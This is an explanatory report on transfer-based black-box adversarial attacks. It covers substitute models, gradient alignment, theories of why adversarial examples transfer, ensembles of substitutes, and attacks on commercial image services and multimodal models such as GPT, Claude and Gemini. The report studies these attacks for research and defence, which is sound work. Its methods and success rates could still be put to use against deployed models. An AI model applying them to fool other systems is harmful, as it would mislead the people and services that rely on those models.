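Amazon and Google offered similar services, and the researchers trained a digit classifier on each, with an accuracy of about 92%. This time they also tried logistic regression as the substitute, a much simpler model that adds up weighted pixel values for each digit. The table gives the share of altered images that each service misclassified, again with a change of 0.3:

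| Queries used in training | Amazon, neural network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, neural network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (refined method) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The refined method doubles the set for only three rounds. In each later round, it extends only 400 randomly chosen inputs, so six rounds take 100 × 2³ + 400 × 3 = 2,000 queries. It also reverses the direction of the steps every few rounds, because repeated steps in one direction push the images outside the permitted brightness range.

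The logistic regression substitute did especially well against Amazon after 800 queries because Amazon's service also used logistic regression, as the researchers later learned from its documentation. They never found out what Google used.

Those 800 queries were enough to produce 10,000 altered images, or about one query for every twelve images. The saving is smaller for an attacker with a single input to disguise, who still has to make all the queries needed to train the substitute. It also depends on accepting some failures, because an attacker who wants to know which images work before using them needs at least one more query for each.

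All these attacks used labels alone. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, but the researchers discarded them. NIST (2025) describes the substitutes as trained with "score-based queries", which doesn't fit its own definition of score-based attacks. The mistake matters to a model owner deciding which outputs to reveal, because hiding the probabilities would not have stopped these attacks.

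### How poor the copy can be

The substitute that started from hand-drawn digits misclassified about a third of the test images, yet its adversarial examples fooled MetaMind only 5.5 percentage points less often than those from the more accurate substitute. A substitute needs to respond to small input changes in roughly the same directions as the target, but it doesn't need to classify every image correctly.

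Papernot and colleagues checked this on their own digit model by comparing the signs of the two gradients pixel by pixel. Near the centre of the image, where the digits are, the signs agreed more often than chance would predict, and agreement increased as the substitute was trained. An attacker would need far more queries to make an exact copy. They cite earlier work by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who used 108,200 label queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a small neural network. The substitutes that Papernot and colleagues trained with 2,000 queries had over 100,000 parameters, but these did not need to match the target's.

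The evidence is mixed on whether a substitute's accuracy affects how well its adversarial examples transfer. In a test on 43 kinds of traffic sign, examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred as well as those from two substitutes with 71.42%, or better. The researchers concluded that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated. But they tested only three substitutes, and their comparison of nine substitutes for a digit model suggests that accuracy may matter. The six that were more than 74% accurate fooled the target with 61% to 76% of their examples, while the other three, which were 69% to 71% accurate, fooled it with only 43% to 54%. Those three were also the only ones without convolutional layers, so either the lower accuracy or the different design could explain the gap. An inaccurate substitute can be enough for an attack, but a more accurate one with a suitable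 design probably helps.

### What the founding experiment leaves open

The three companies hosted the target models, but the researchers had supplied the training data and owned the models. This made the test safe, and they told all three companies about it. It also meant that they did not attack a model a business relied on. The task was easy too, with ten classes of small greyscale images on plain backgrounds.

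The size of the change is a bigger reservation. A shift of 0.3 changes every pixel by about 76 of 255 brightness levels, six times what Ilyas and colleagues allowed in their attacks on photographs. Papernot and colleagues say that people can still recognize the digit, but the change is visible, and they acknowledge that this method makes relatively large changes that people may detect more easily. Much of the attack's success depended on the size of the change. Against a digit model that they trained themselves, one substitute's success rate was 85.22% at a change of 0.5 and 22.35% at 0.25.

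The method also seems to do much worse on colour photographs. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, compared several ways of training substitutes on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. With 150,000 queries that returned only labels, a method they call JPBA, apparently the one from 2016, fooled the target in 7% to 11% of untargeted attempts.

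One method trains the substitute on pictures from an image generator instead of growing the training set step by step. The attacker asks the generator for "a photo of" each class, trains the substitute on the results, and then has the target label some of the pictures once each. This method had a success rate of 64% to 71%. The substitute was 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 before any queries to the target, and 87.86% accurate after 200,000 queries. Most of its accuracy therefore came from the image generator, which was trained on a large collection of other people's pictures.

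### When the substitute is a different kind of model

An outsider may not know whether the target is a neural network. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) tested how much this matters with five kinds of digit classifier: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours. A support vector machine places its boundary as far as possible from the closest training examples. A nearest-neighbour model copies the label of the most similar training image.

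They first trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. More than 94% of the adversarial examples made for one logistic regression model also fooled another. For neural networks, the rate was at least 49%. The other three kinds of model were more resistant.

Then they tested examples made for one kind of model on the others. The decision tree was the easiest to fool, with error rates between 47% and 89% depending on which model the examples were made for. The neural network was the hardest, at 0.8% to 38%. An ensemble in which all five models voted misclassified up to 44% of the examples. The examples made for the decision tree altered the images about a tenth as much as most of the others did, so some of the lowest error rates may be due to a weaker attack rather than a more robust model.

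Adversarial examples made for a logistic regression model transferred surprisingly well to other models. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of them, and the decision tree 87.42%. This is why the researchers tried such a simple substitute against Amazon and Google.

Substitutes copied a decision tree less accurately than they copied most other models. Neural network substitutes eventually gave the same label as most targets for 77% to 89% of test images, but matched the decision tree on only 49% to 63%. Logistic regression substitutes matched it on 34% to 42%. A smooth model may not reproduce a tree's abrupt changes in output well, which could make lenders' tree-based models harder to copy. Those models still aren't safe, because the tree also misclassified most of the adversarial examples made for a logistic regression model. But that model was trained on the original training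 images, so an outsider would need similar data, such as a public set of loan records, to build the same kind of substitute for a credit model.

### Guiding queries with a ready-made model

An attacker can download a neural network already trained on ImageNet and use it as the substitute, which avoids the queries needed to train one. But this substitute wasn't trained on the target's outputs, so the direction it gives for changing an image may be wrong for the target. Several newer attacks therefore take a direction from the pretrained model and use a few queries to the target to check and correct it.

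In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024), the attacker first runs a white-box attack on the substitute and uses halving to bring the result back to the target's boundary. The attacker then computes several gradients on the substitute, at different points between the original and the altered image, and uses the target's labels to pick the one that allows the smallest change. When these gradients stop helping, the attacker switches to HopSkipJump's method.

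The table shows untargeted success rates on two ImageNet models for attacks that used only the models' predicted labels. An attempt counted as a success if the Euclidean norm of the change was at most a tenth of the image's. The guided attack used ResNet-18 as its substitute model.

| Target | Attack | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | HopSkipJump | 2.2% | 10.2% | 40.8% |
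| VGG-16 | Sign-OPT | 11.4% | 13.6% | 15.7% |
| VGG-16 | Guided attack | 65.5% | 69.2% | 80.9% |
| EfficientNet-b3 | HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 5.2% | 24.6% |
| EfficientNet-b3 | Sign-OPT | 5.5% | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| EfficientNet-b3 | Guided attack | 33.8% | 38.2% | 55.2% |

The guided attack gets most of its success from the first 100 queries. On VGG-16, using 1,000 queries instead adds only 15 points to the success rate. Most of the success seems to come from the substitute, while the queries help in some cases where its first suggestion fails.

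A substitute alone is not enough, though. An earlier hybrid, the Biased Boundary Attack, used the same substitute against VGG-16 and succeeded on 6.3% of images after 100 queries and 40.6% after 1,000, which is hardly better than HopSkipJump. Guidance from the substitute also helps little when the two models disagree. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, Park and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 22.5% after 1,000 queries, compared with 22.1% for HopSkipJump, which uses no substitute.

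An attacker thus needs to know how far to trust the substitute. Prior-OPT, the attack in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, measures this during the search. It builds on OPT and Sign-OPT, and again tries to shorten g(θ), the distance to the boundary in direction θ. With one substitute, the estimated gradient of that distance is:

[g(θ + σp) − g(θ)] / σ × p + [g(θ + σv) − g(θ)] / σ × v

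Here p is the direction obtained from the substitute, v combines random directions as in Sign-OPT, and σ is a small number. Each bracket measures how much the distance to the target's boundary changes when the search direction θ turns slightly towards p or v. If p is useless, the first bracket is close to zero and p contributes almost nothing to the estimate. If p points the wrong way, the bracket's sign reverses it. The attack then turns θ against the estimated gradient to shrink the distance.

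According to the accompanying theory, the estimate should be better than Sign-OPT's if the cosine similarity between p and the true gradient (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) has an absolute value above about √(2 / πd), where d is the number of input values. For an image with 150,528 values, this threshold is 0.002. A random direction reaches about this value on average, so almost any real resemblance between the two models improves the estimate.

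A substitute helps more when it resembles the target model. Against ResNet-101, one substitute cut the average size of the change to the input after 10,000 queries from 4.8 to 2.2. Against a Swin Transformer, which has a different design, one substitute cut it only from 9.9 to 9.6, but five substitutes, four of them transformers or close relatives, cut it to 2.6. The 2024 attack can still be the better choice when the query budget is very small. Against another transformer, its average change after 1,000 queries was 12.9, compared with 26.5 for Prior-OPT with two substitutes. After 10,000 queries, the average was 4.5 for the 2024 attack and 3.6 for Prior-OPT.

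These gains are for untargeted attacks. When the attack on that second transformer had to produce a particular wrong label, Prior-OPT with two substitutes ended with an average change of 12.7 after 20,000 queries, while Sign-OPT reached a smaller change of 8.3 without a substitute. A few photographs of the target class can guide targeted attacks instead. In a preliminary test for *GuidedRay* on ImageNet, directions based on such a photograph led to the target label 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions based on a photograph of another class.

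Direct queries can also beat a substitute when the service returns scores. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on eleven image classifiers. Both alter a picture through an image generator, with no fixed limit on the size of the change. The paper's score-based attack, using up to 720 queries per image, reduced the classifiers' average accuracy to 12.1%. The strongest attack that relied on transfer alone reduced it to 17.7%, and its pictures looked less natural by a standard measure of image quality. But the transfer attack did not query the targets at all, so an attacker with thousands of images would need up to 720 queries for each one to gain the extra 5.6 percentage points.

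## Why do inputs made for one model fool another?

An attack through a substitute works only if the change that misleads the substitute also moves the target's score far enough in the same direction. For linear models, a short calculation shows how far the score moves.

Let w be the target's weights and v the substitute's. With white-box access, the attacker would move the input along w, which raises the score fastest. With only the substitute, the attacker moves it along v. A step of length e then changes the target's score by:

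change in score = e × (w · v) / ‖v‖ = e × ‖w‖ × cos θ

Here w · v is the sum of the products of matching weights, and the norm ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. θ is the angle between the two weight vectors, which for linear models are the gradients. The size of the substitute's weights cancels out, so only their direction matters.

Suppose the target's weights have norm 1 and the input is 0.5 short of the decision boundary:

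| Direction of the step | Cosine | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own gradient | 1 | 0.5 |
| The gradient of a fairly good substitute | 0.5 | 1 |
| A typical random direction among 10,000 inputs | 0.01 | 50 |

A random direction among n inputs has a cosine of about 1/√n with the target model's direction, and half the time it points the wrong way. Suppose the inputs are 10,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and a step of 0.5 in the best direction fools the model. Spread evenly, that step changes each pixel by 0.005. A substitute whose direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the model's needs a step of 1, which changes each pixel by 0.01 and is still invisible. A random direction needs a step of about 50, which changes each pixel by half the full range. An imperfect substitute is therefore much better for the attacker than none. The loan applicant's crude copy, with weights of 0.3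 and −2.5 instead of 0.6 and −1.5, has a cosine of 0.97 with the lender's formula, so she needs a step of 5.1 instead of 4.95 when she follows it.

The formula is only an approximation for neural networks, because they are nonlinear. It also doesn't explain why two models trained separately by different people should have similar gradients. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

### Shared linear behaviour

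*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks are easy to fool because they are too linear. If a linear model has 10,000 weights of size 0.01, shifting every input by 0.005 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 0.5. Adding more inputs increases the total without making any single change larger. Designers build networks mostly from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so small changes add up in networks the same way.

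Linearity may also explain transfer. A linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data. If networks trained on the same task all behave somewhat like that classifier, they will have similar gradients and make similar mistakes.

Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave them to a simple linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is far from linear because it responds strongly only near certain stored points. When the deep network and the linear classifier both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer but doesn't explain every shared mistake.

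Later work has challenged the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the linear pieces that make up a network's output along a line and found more in the direction of the fast gradient sign method than in random directions, the opposite of what the explanation assumes. This rules out exact linearity near the input, but a line with many small bends can still be nearly straight overall, so the networks may still share a rough slope. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) recounts Tanay and Griffin's objection that some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples, so linearity alone isn't enough to produce them.

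### Many directions that work

The gradient is the most efficient direction for an attack, but not the only one. An attacker who may move twice the minimum distance can use any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least 0.5. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, worked out how many such directions can be at right angles to one another:

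number of directions = 1 / cosine², rounded down, and never more than the number of inputs

A change of twice the minimum distance allows 4 directions, and a change of ten times allows 100. With more directions, it is more likely that some also work on a second model. This is probably one reason the success of Papernot and colleagues' attacks depended so heavily on the size of the change.

Tramèr's group tested two simple digit-recognition networks and found, on average, 44 perpendicular directions in which an input could be changed to fool the first. About 25 of these also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the second network 89% of the time. With two convolutional networks, about 15 directions fooled the first, and only 2 of these also fooled the second. *PubDef* (2023) later compared 264 adversarial versions of the same photograph made on different models. It found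 some evidence that the changes lie in a small shared set of directions, but only for versions made on robustly trained models.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the two models' boundaries. When they moved a digit in the adversarial direction, it reached the first network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. The attack was allowed a distance of 5, which was more than enough to cross both.

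An attacker can fool a model without training a substitute. In one experiment, images of 3s and 7s were each shifted toward the other digit, along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. This cut a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a deep network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. Anyone with examples of both classes can compute this direction, so some of the vulnerability that models share comes from the data.

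Transfer isn't inevitable, though. The same researchers marked two central pixels in each image, with opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear model can't use this pattern, because neither pixel is informative alone. A quadratic model, which can multiply pixels together, relied on it. Small changes still fooled each model, but changes made for one no longer fooled the other. Before the researchers added the marks, more than 60% of the examples had transferred.

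### Patterns that people don't notice

The marked pixels were artificial, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary photographs are full of predictive patterns that people can't see. In their account, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, they define:

useful feature: the average of y × f(x) is above zero

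robust feature: the average of y × f(x + δ) stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst permitted change δ for each input

A non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary inputs, but a small change to the input can reverse what the feature indicates. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor the shape of an ear over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same textures, and an attack that alters those textures will fool both.

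To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph slightly so that an ordinary model gave it a particular wrong label, then recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, the resulting dataset looks badly mislabelled, with photographs of cats marked "dog". They trained a new model on this dataset and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

The new model was right 63.3% of the time when the wrong labels were random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. Some of the new model's accuracy may come from traces of visible features that the alterations added. So in a second version, the researchers gave all photographs from the same class the same wrong label. A model that learned the visible features of these photographs would get the test photographs wrong, but this one was right 43.7% of the time. It must have learned mostly from the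 small alterations, so they contained real information about the classes.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports training five network designs on images that had been altered to fool a ResNet-50 and labelled with the class it mistook them for. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones that ordinary adversarial examples from ResNet-50 fooled most often. Five designs is a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if transfer comes from shared features.

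Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this account has limits. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer, and models trained on them learned nothing useful. This supports the link between features and transfer, but it also shows that some adversarial examples are quirks of one model. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features are less alien than they seem, because they rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones.

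### What makes one pair of models transfer better than another

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the linear formula using a model's error instead of its score, and used it to separate the causes of an attack's success. The norm of the gradient depends only on the target and measures how vulnerable it is, while the cosine depends on both the target and the substitute. They added a third factor, how much the substitute's error at a given input varies when it is retrained on a fresh sample of the same data. If the error varies a lot, the attack may be exploiting an accident of one training run.

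They tested all three on models that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the target and the substitute on separate sets of 5,900 digits each, and the attacker never queried the target. For each kind of model, they trained a flexible version and a more restrained one, for example by penalising large weights. The restrained versions had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. On average, the restrained versions were also better substitutes, apparently because their errors varied less between training samples, but the changes they produced were more visible. Substitutes trained on only a fifth of the data did about as well.

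Gradient alignment also predicted transfer. The higher the cosine similarity between two models' gradients, the closer the transferred attack came to matching the damage of a white-box attack. The target's owner can compute this similarity much faster than they can run the attack, but an outsider can't measure it without the target's gradient.

The advice to choose a simple substitute may not hold for larger models. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of commercial image services by Mao and colleagues, in which attacks built on simple substitutes did not necessarily transfer better. Still, attacks that fit the substitute too closely do seem to transfer less well. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on models that match pictures to captions, complicated attacks mostly raised the substitute's error, with little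 gain on other models. The paper's simpler attack transferred better and took about 36% as long.

Demontis and colleagues' results for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, matter for lenders. The forests were easy to fool on images of digits. One tree checked whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, so raising it from 0 to 0.028 changed the tree's answer. The forests were much more robust on Android malware, where the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 possible features to a program, because so few changes rarely affect every tree. A loan applicant can also change only a few answers, but the form may have only twenty, so each answer probably affects many trees.

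### When the gradients barely agree

On large image models, gradient alignment seems to explain much less. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared five ImageNet networks and found average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between their gradients. A random direction would have a cosine of about 0.003. By the linear formula, a cosine of 0.02 means the attacker needs a change 50 times as large as with white-box access.

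Transfer required much larger changes than fooling the original model. Changes averaging about 1.2 to 1.6 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel value (root mean square) were enough to fool the model they were made for, but fooled the other four models on at most 16% of images. At about 23 levels, 61% to 95% of the images fooled the other models. Random noise of about the same size caused errors on 14% to 33% of the images, so transfer doesn't account for all of the errors at that level.

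Liu and colleagues then altered one photograph in two directions, along one network's gradient and along a random direction, and mapped the labels each network gave to the altered versions. The boundaries of the correctly labeled region lined up well across all five networks. At least for this photograph, the boundaries were much more similar across networks than the gradient directions at the original image were.

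*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) points to a possible reason. A substitute's gradient combines a part that other models share and a part specific to that substitute, which consists mostly of fine, pixel-to-pixel detail. Enough of this detail could bring the cosine between the substitute's gradient and the target's close to zero, even when the shared part is still useful to an attacker.

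### Why a chosen wrong answer transfers less readily

An untargeted attack on an ImageNet model succeeds if the altered picture gets any of the 999 wrong labels. A targeted attack has to produce one particular label, and the region of images with that label may be in a different place for the target model than for the model used to make the attack. For the mapped photograph, the networks gave the same label to images near the original but different labels to images further away, even when the networks were all ResNets.

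Two models that misclassify the same picture often give it different wrong labels. When Liu and colleagues altered pictures using one network's gradient, two networks that were both wrong gave the same label only 13% to 35% of the time. That rate is much lower than the 84.6% for the deep network and the linear classifier on digits, partly because there are 1,000 labels instead of ten. Some of the agreement may have little to do with the original picture, since "jigsaw puzzle" was the most common wrong label on four of the five networks in a related test.

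When the researchers chose the wrong label in advance, the attack worked on the substitute for every image but produced that label on another network at most 4% of the time. Single-step attacks rarely produced it even on the substitute. The researchers think this is because changing an image in a single direction reaches few labels. In the two directions they mapped, no network gave more than 21 of its 1,000 labels. The difficulty of producing a chosen label does not protect a lender whose model only approves or declines.

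### Using several substitutes at once

Liu's group reasoned that a picture that fools several models is more likely to fool another. They searched for a single altered picture x′ that solves:

minimise −log(a₁P₁ + a₂P₂ + … + aₖPₖ) + λ × distance from the original

Each P is the probability that one substitute gives to the wanted label for x′, and the weights a add up to 1. The constant λ controls how strongly the search penalises large changes. They set λ to zero and controlled the size of the change through the search's step size instead.

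The linear formula shows why this can help. Suppose every substitute's gradient has the same cosine c with the target's gradient and with each other's. Averaging k of these gradients gives a direction whose cosine with the target's is:

c × √k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

Averaging the substitutes partly cancels the parts specific to each, while the shared part remains. This helps most when each substitute is a poor guide on its own. With four substitutes and a cosine of 0.5, averaging raises the cosine to 0.63, so the attacker in the first example needs a step of 0.79 instead of 1. With a cosine of 0.02, averaging raises it to 0.039, which nearly halves the necessary step.

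Liu's group held out each of the five networks in turn as the target and built the attack on the other four. The table compares the results with those of the best single substitute for each target:

| Target | Wanted label, best single substitute | Wanted label, four substitutes | Any wrong label, best single substitute | Any wrong label, four substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 5% | 38% | 81% | 100% |
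| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 87% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 46% | 83% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 81% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 95% | 95% |

The targeted attacks changed the pictures by about 31 brightness levels in both cases, so the gain doesn't come from a larger change. Untargeted attacks needed a change of about 17 levels with four substitutes, compared with 23 with one. The three ResNets were the easiest to fool into giving a chosen label, probably because the substitutes included two closely related models for each.

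The researchers then sent their pictures to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. They knew nothing about its model or training data, its labels differed from ImageNet's, and they built the attack without querying it. Most of the untargeted pictures fooled the service. Of 100 targeted pictures made with VGG-16 alone, 57% got labels unrelated to the true content, and 2% got labels close to the target. With four substitutes, the figures were 76% and 18%. For example, Clarifai labelled a picture of rose hips, altered towards "stupa" (a Buddhist monument), as "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

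These figures are less reliable than the laboratory ones because the label sets differed, and the researchers judged by eye whether a label was close enough. The pictures made with four substitutes were also altered more, by about 31 levels compared with 24. In the laboratory, larger changes didn't help a single substitute produce the wanted label, so the rise from 2% to 18% is probably real. But some of the rise from 57% to 76% may come from the extra distortion.

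Attackers still use groups of substitute models. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) used four substitutes to reach an average success rate of 82% against eight defences, and *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment* describes such groups as part of the dominant approach to transfer attacks in 2026.

### Where the explanations agree and compete

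Linearity mainly explains how many small changes add up to a large one, and shared features why two models respond to the same changes. Both imply that attacks should transfer better between models trained on similar data. Alecci and colleagues found this using photographs collected separately from Google and Bing for three two-class tasks. Attacks transferred less well when the substitute's photographs came from a different search engine than the target's, or when the two models differed in design or class balance.

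Researchers disagree about whether the models or the data are at fault. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the kinds of model people choose and hoped that less linear ones would resist attack. Ilyas and colleagues blamed the data. They rebuilt the training photographs to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained model uses, and ordinary training on these produced a fairly robust model. The marked-pixel experiment also supports the explanation that attacks transfer through shared features, because both models were accurate and easy to fool, but attacks stopped transferring once the models relied on different patterns.

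*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes another cause, inside the network. A network often represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. Raising the signal for one concept slightly raises or lowers others, and an attacker can combine many of these side effects. In small artificial networks, the group calculated the best attack from the overlaps alone, and attacks found by ordinary gradient search matched it with a cosine similarity of 0.92 or more. As the networks' internal arrangements became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Correlations in the training data influence the arrangement, which would explain why separately trained networks come to share it.

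Stevinson and colleagues present this as a sufficient but not necessary cause, and as a complement to the older explanations. The linear models whose adversarial inputs transfer so well have no hidden layers in which concepts could overlap, so it can't be the full explanation.

Two networks can share weaknesses even if their internals differ. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers networks that compute the same function but whose internal values are rotated relative to each other. Any altered input that fools one must fool the other, but a change made directly to one network's internal values will usually fail on the other. This is compatible with Stevinson's account, because a rotation leaves the angles between concepts unchanged. An attacker using a prediction API can alter only the input, so differences in internal layout alone offer no protection.

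Recent studies disagree about which substitute models work best. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained models make better substitutes because they rely on broader, more meaningful parts of the image that other models also use. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that the best substitute depends on the target. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the gradients of robust targets were closer to those of robust substitutes than to those of ordinary ones, even when the robust models had very different designs. But attacks made on a robust substitute were less effective against ordinary targets.

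Transfer also depends on the kind of attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared detectors of faked images. For one attack, transfer depended more on whether two detectors shared the same underlying network, and for another, more on whether they shared pretraining and training data. If few examples transfer from a single substitute, the owner can't conclude that the target model is robust, because the substitute may just have been a poor match for it.

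## How well do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

Most of the success rates so far come from models that the researchers ran themselves, and the tests on commercial services were small. The attack on Google Cloud Vision produced one published image, and the Clarifai figures depended on the researchers' own reading of the labels. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, measuring transfer against Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud Vision, and the image services of Alibaba and Baidu.

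### Four image services and 180 ways to attack them

The services had two tasks, naming the object in a photograph and classifying a face as male or female. An attacker who relies on transfer has to choose the substitute's design, its training data and the white-box attack to run on it, so the researchers varied all three. They used three network designs, including ResNets of three depths. They trained some substitutes from scratch and adapted others from networks already trained on ImageNet, and they ran nine attacks. This gave 180 combinations, which they applied to 200 photographs to make 36,000 altered images. For object recognition, the substitutes learned ten classes from only about 500 photographs each.

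Scoring the results was harder than in a laboratory. When the researchers sent Rekognition a picture of the digit zero, it returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", each with a score above 96%, but no digit. For a photograph of a baseball, it returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. Neither answer is wrong, but a test that required the expected label to be ranked first would count both as errors and overstate the attack's success. Mao and colleagues adapted the usual measures to allow for this. The result for the zero also shows why Papernot's experiments on handwritten digits are weak evidence about general-purpose image services.

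Transfer attacks did poorly on average across all settings, but some choices worked consistently, such as the single-step fast gradient sign method on object recognition. Attacks that take one large step generally beat those that take many small ones. Algorithms designed to produce any wrong label beat those designed to produce a particular one, even when the researchers scored both on producing a particular label. This is probably because the more precise algorithms fit the substitute too closely, and some of them stop as soon as they fool it, which leaves no margin for a target whose boundary lies slightly further away.

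Targeted attacks also had a success rate significantly above zero, although earlier tests had found that they almost never transfer. But Mao and colleagues used whatever wrong label the substitute model gave as the target, which is easier for an attacker to achieve than a label chosen in advance.

Several recommendations from laboratory studies did not hold for the commercial services. A substitute model of medium depth could beat both shallower and deeper ones. No network design was best overall, though earlier work had favoured VGG. The straight-line size of a change (its L2 norm) predicted success much better than the largest change to any single value. Images with a large maximum change but a small total change often failed as attacks.

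The poor average understates the risk from an informed attacker, because it includes many combinations that such an attacker would avoid. It suggests that an attacker who picks a method without testing it will usually fail. For the same reason, an owner learns little about whether the model is vulnerable from one failed transfer attack.

### Pictures that change what a model describes

Newer tests target multimodal models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which accept pictures along with text and answer in words. The attacker alters a picture so that people still see its original content, but the model describes a second picture that the attacker has chosen. For example, the model might describe a photograph of a bird as a rusty object lying in water. The number of possible answers is unlimited, so this is closer to a targeted attack than to an untargeted one.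 In 2023, an easier, untargeted attack made Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, describe 22% of the pictures incorrectly.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, aimed for a chosen description and still reached much higher rates, with a method called M-Attack. Its substitutes are image encoders, public models that turn a picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings. At each step, the attacker cuts a random piece out of the altered picture, covering between half and all of it, and enlarges the piece to full size. The attacker then adjusts its pixels to increase:

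average over the encoders of cosine(embedding of the piece, embedding of the target picture)

A fixed limit on the change to each pixel value keeps the picture close to the original. The attacker does not query the commercial model until the picture is ready.

The random cropping matters because it spreads recognisable details of the target over the picture. When Li and colleagues matched the whole pictures instead, they got the highest similarity on the substitutes but the lowest success on the commercial models, another case of fitting the substitutes too closely. They also found that in about a fifth of the older attacks' failures, the commercial model gave a vague description with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", because the alteration had disrupted its recognition of the original picture without making it recognise anything else.

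With M-Attack, success exceeded 90% on three OpenAI models, GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The main test used 100 pictures of 224 by 224 pixels.

A successor, M-Attack-V2, has since been tested on much newer models. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the original attack's gradients from one random piece of the picture and the next had a cosine similarity of almost zero, even where the two pieces overlapped. Successive steps therefore changed the picture in unrelated directions. The new version averages the gradients of ten pieces at each step and also aims at a few other pictures that resemble the target, which raised the cosine similarity to about 0.2.

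The table gives the success rates of both versions, first on 100 pairs of pictures and then on 1,000. Grok is a model from xAI, and the three GPT-6 models come from OpenAI.

| Target | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
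| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |

The larger sample lowered every rate for the new version by 1 to 15 points but didn't change which version was better. Adding two more kinds of substitute raised the 100-pair rate to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Finding the sensitive parts of a picture

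The other recent attack, VISTA, tries to find which parts of a picture matter most to the model. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) cover small areas of the picture with a grey square, one at a time. For each area, they ask a multimodal model for a neutral description, then whether the target object is present, and then a question that suggests it is. The attack puts more of its alteration in the areas where the square changes the answers most. With 40 squares, three questions for each and one description of the uncovered picture, this takes 121 queries.

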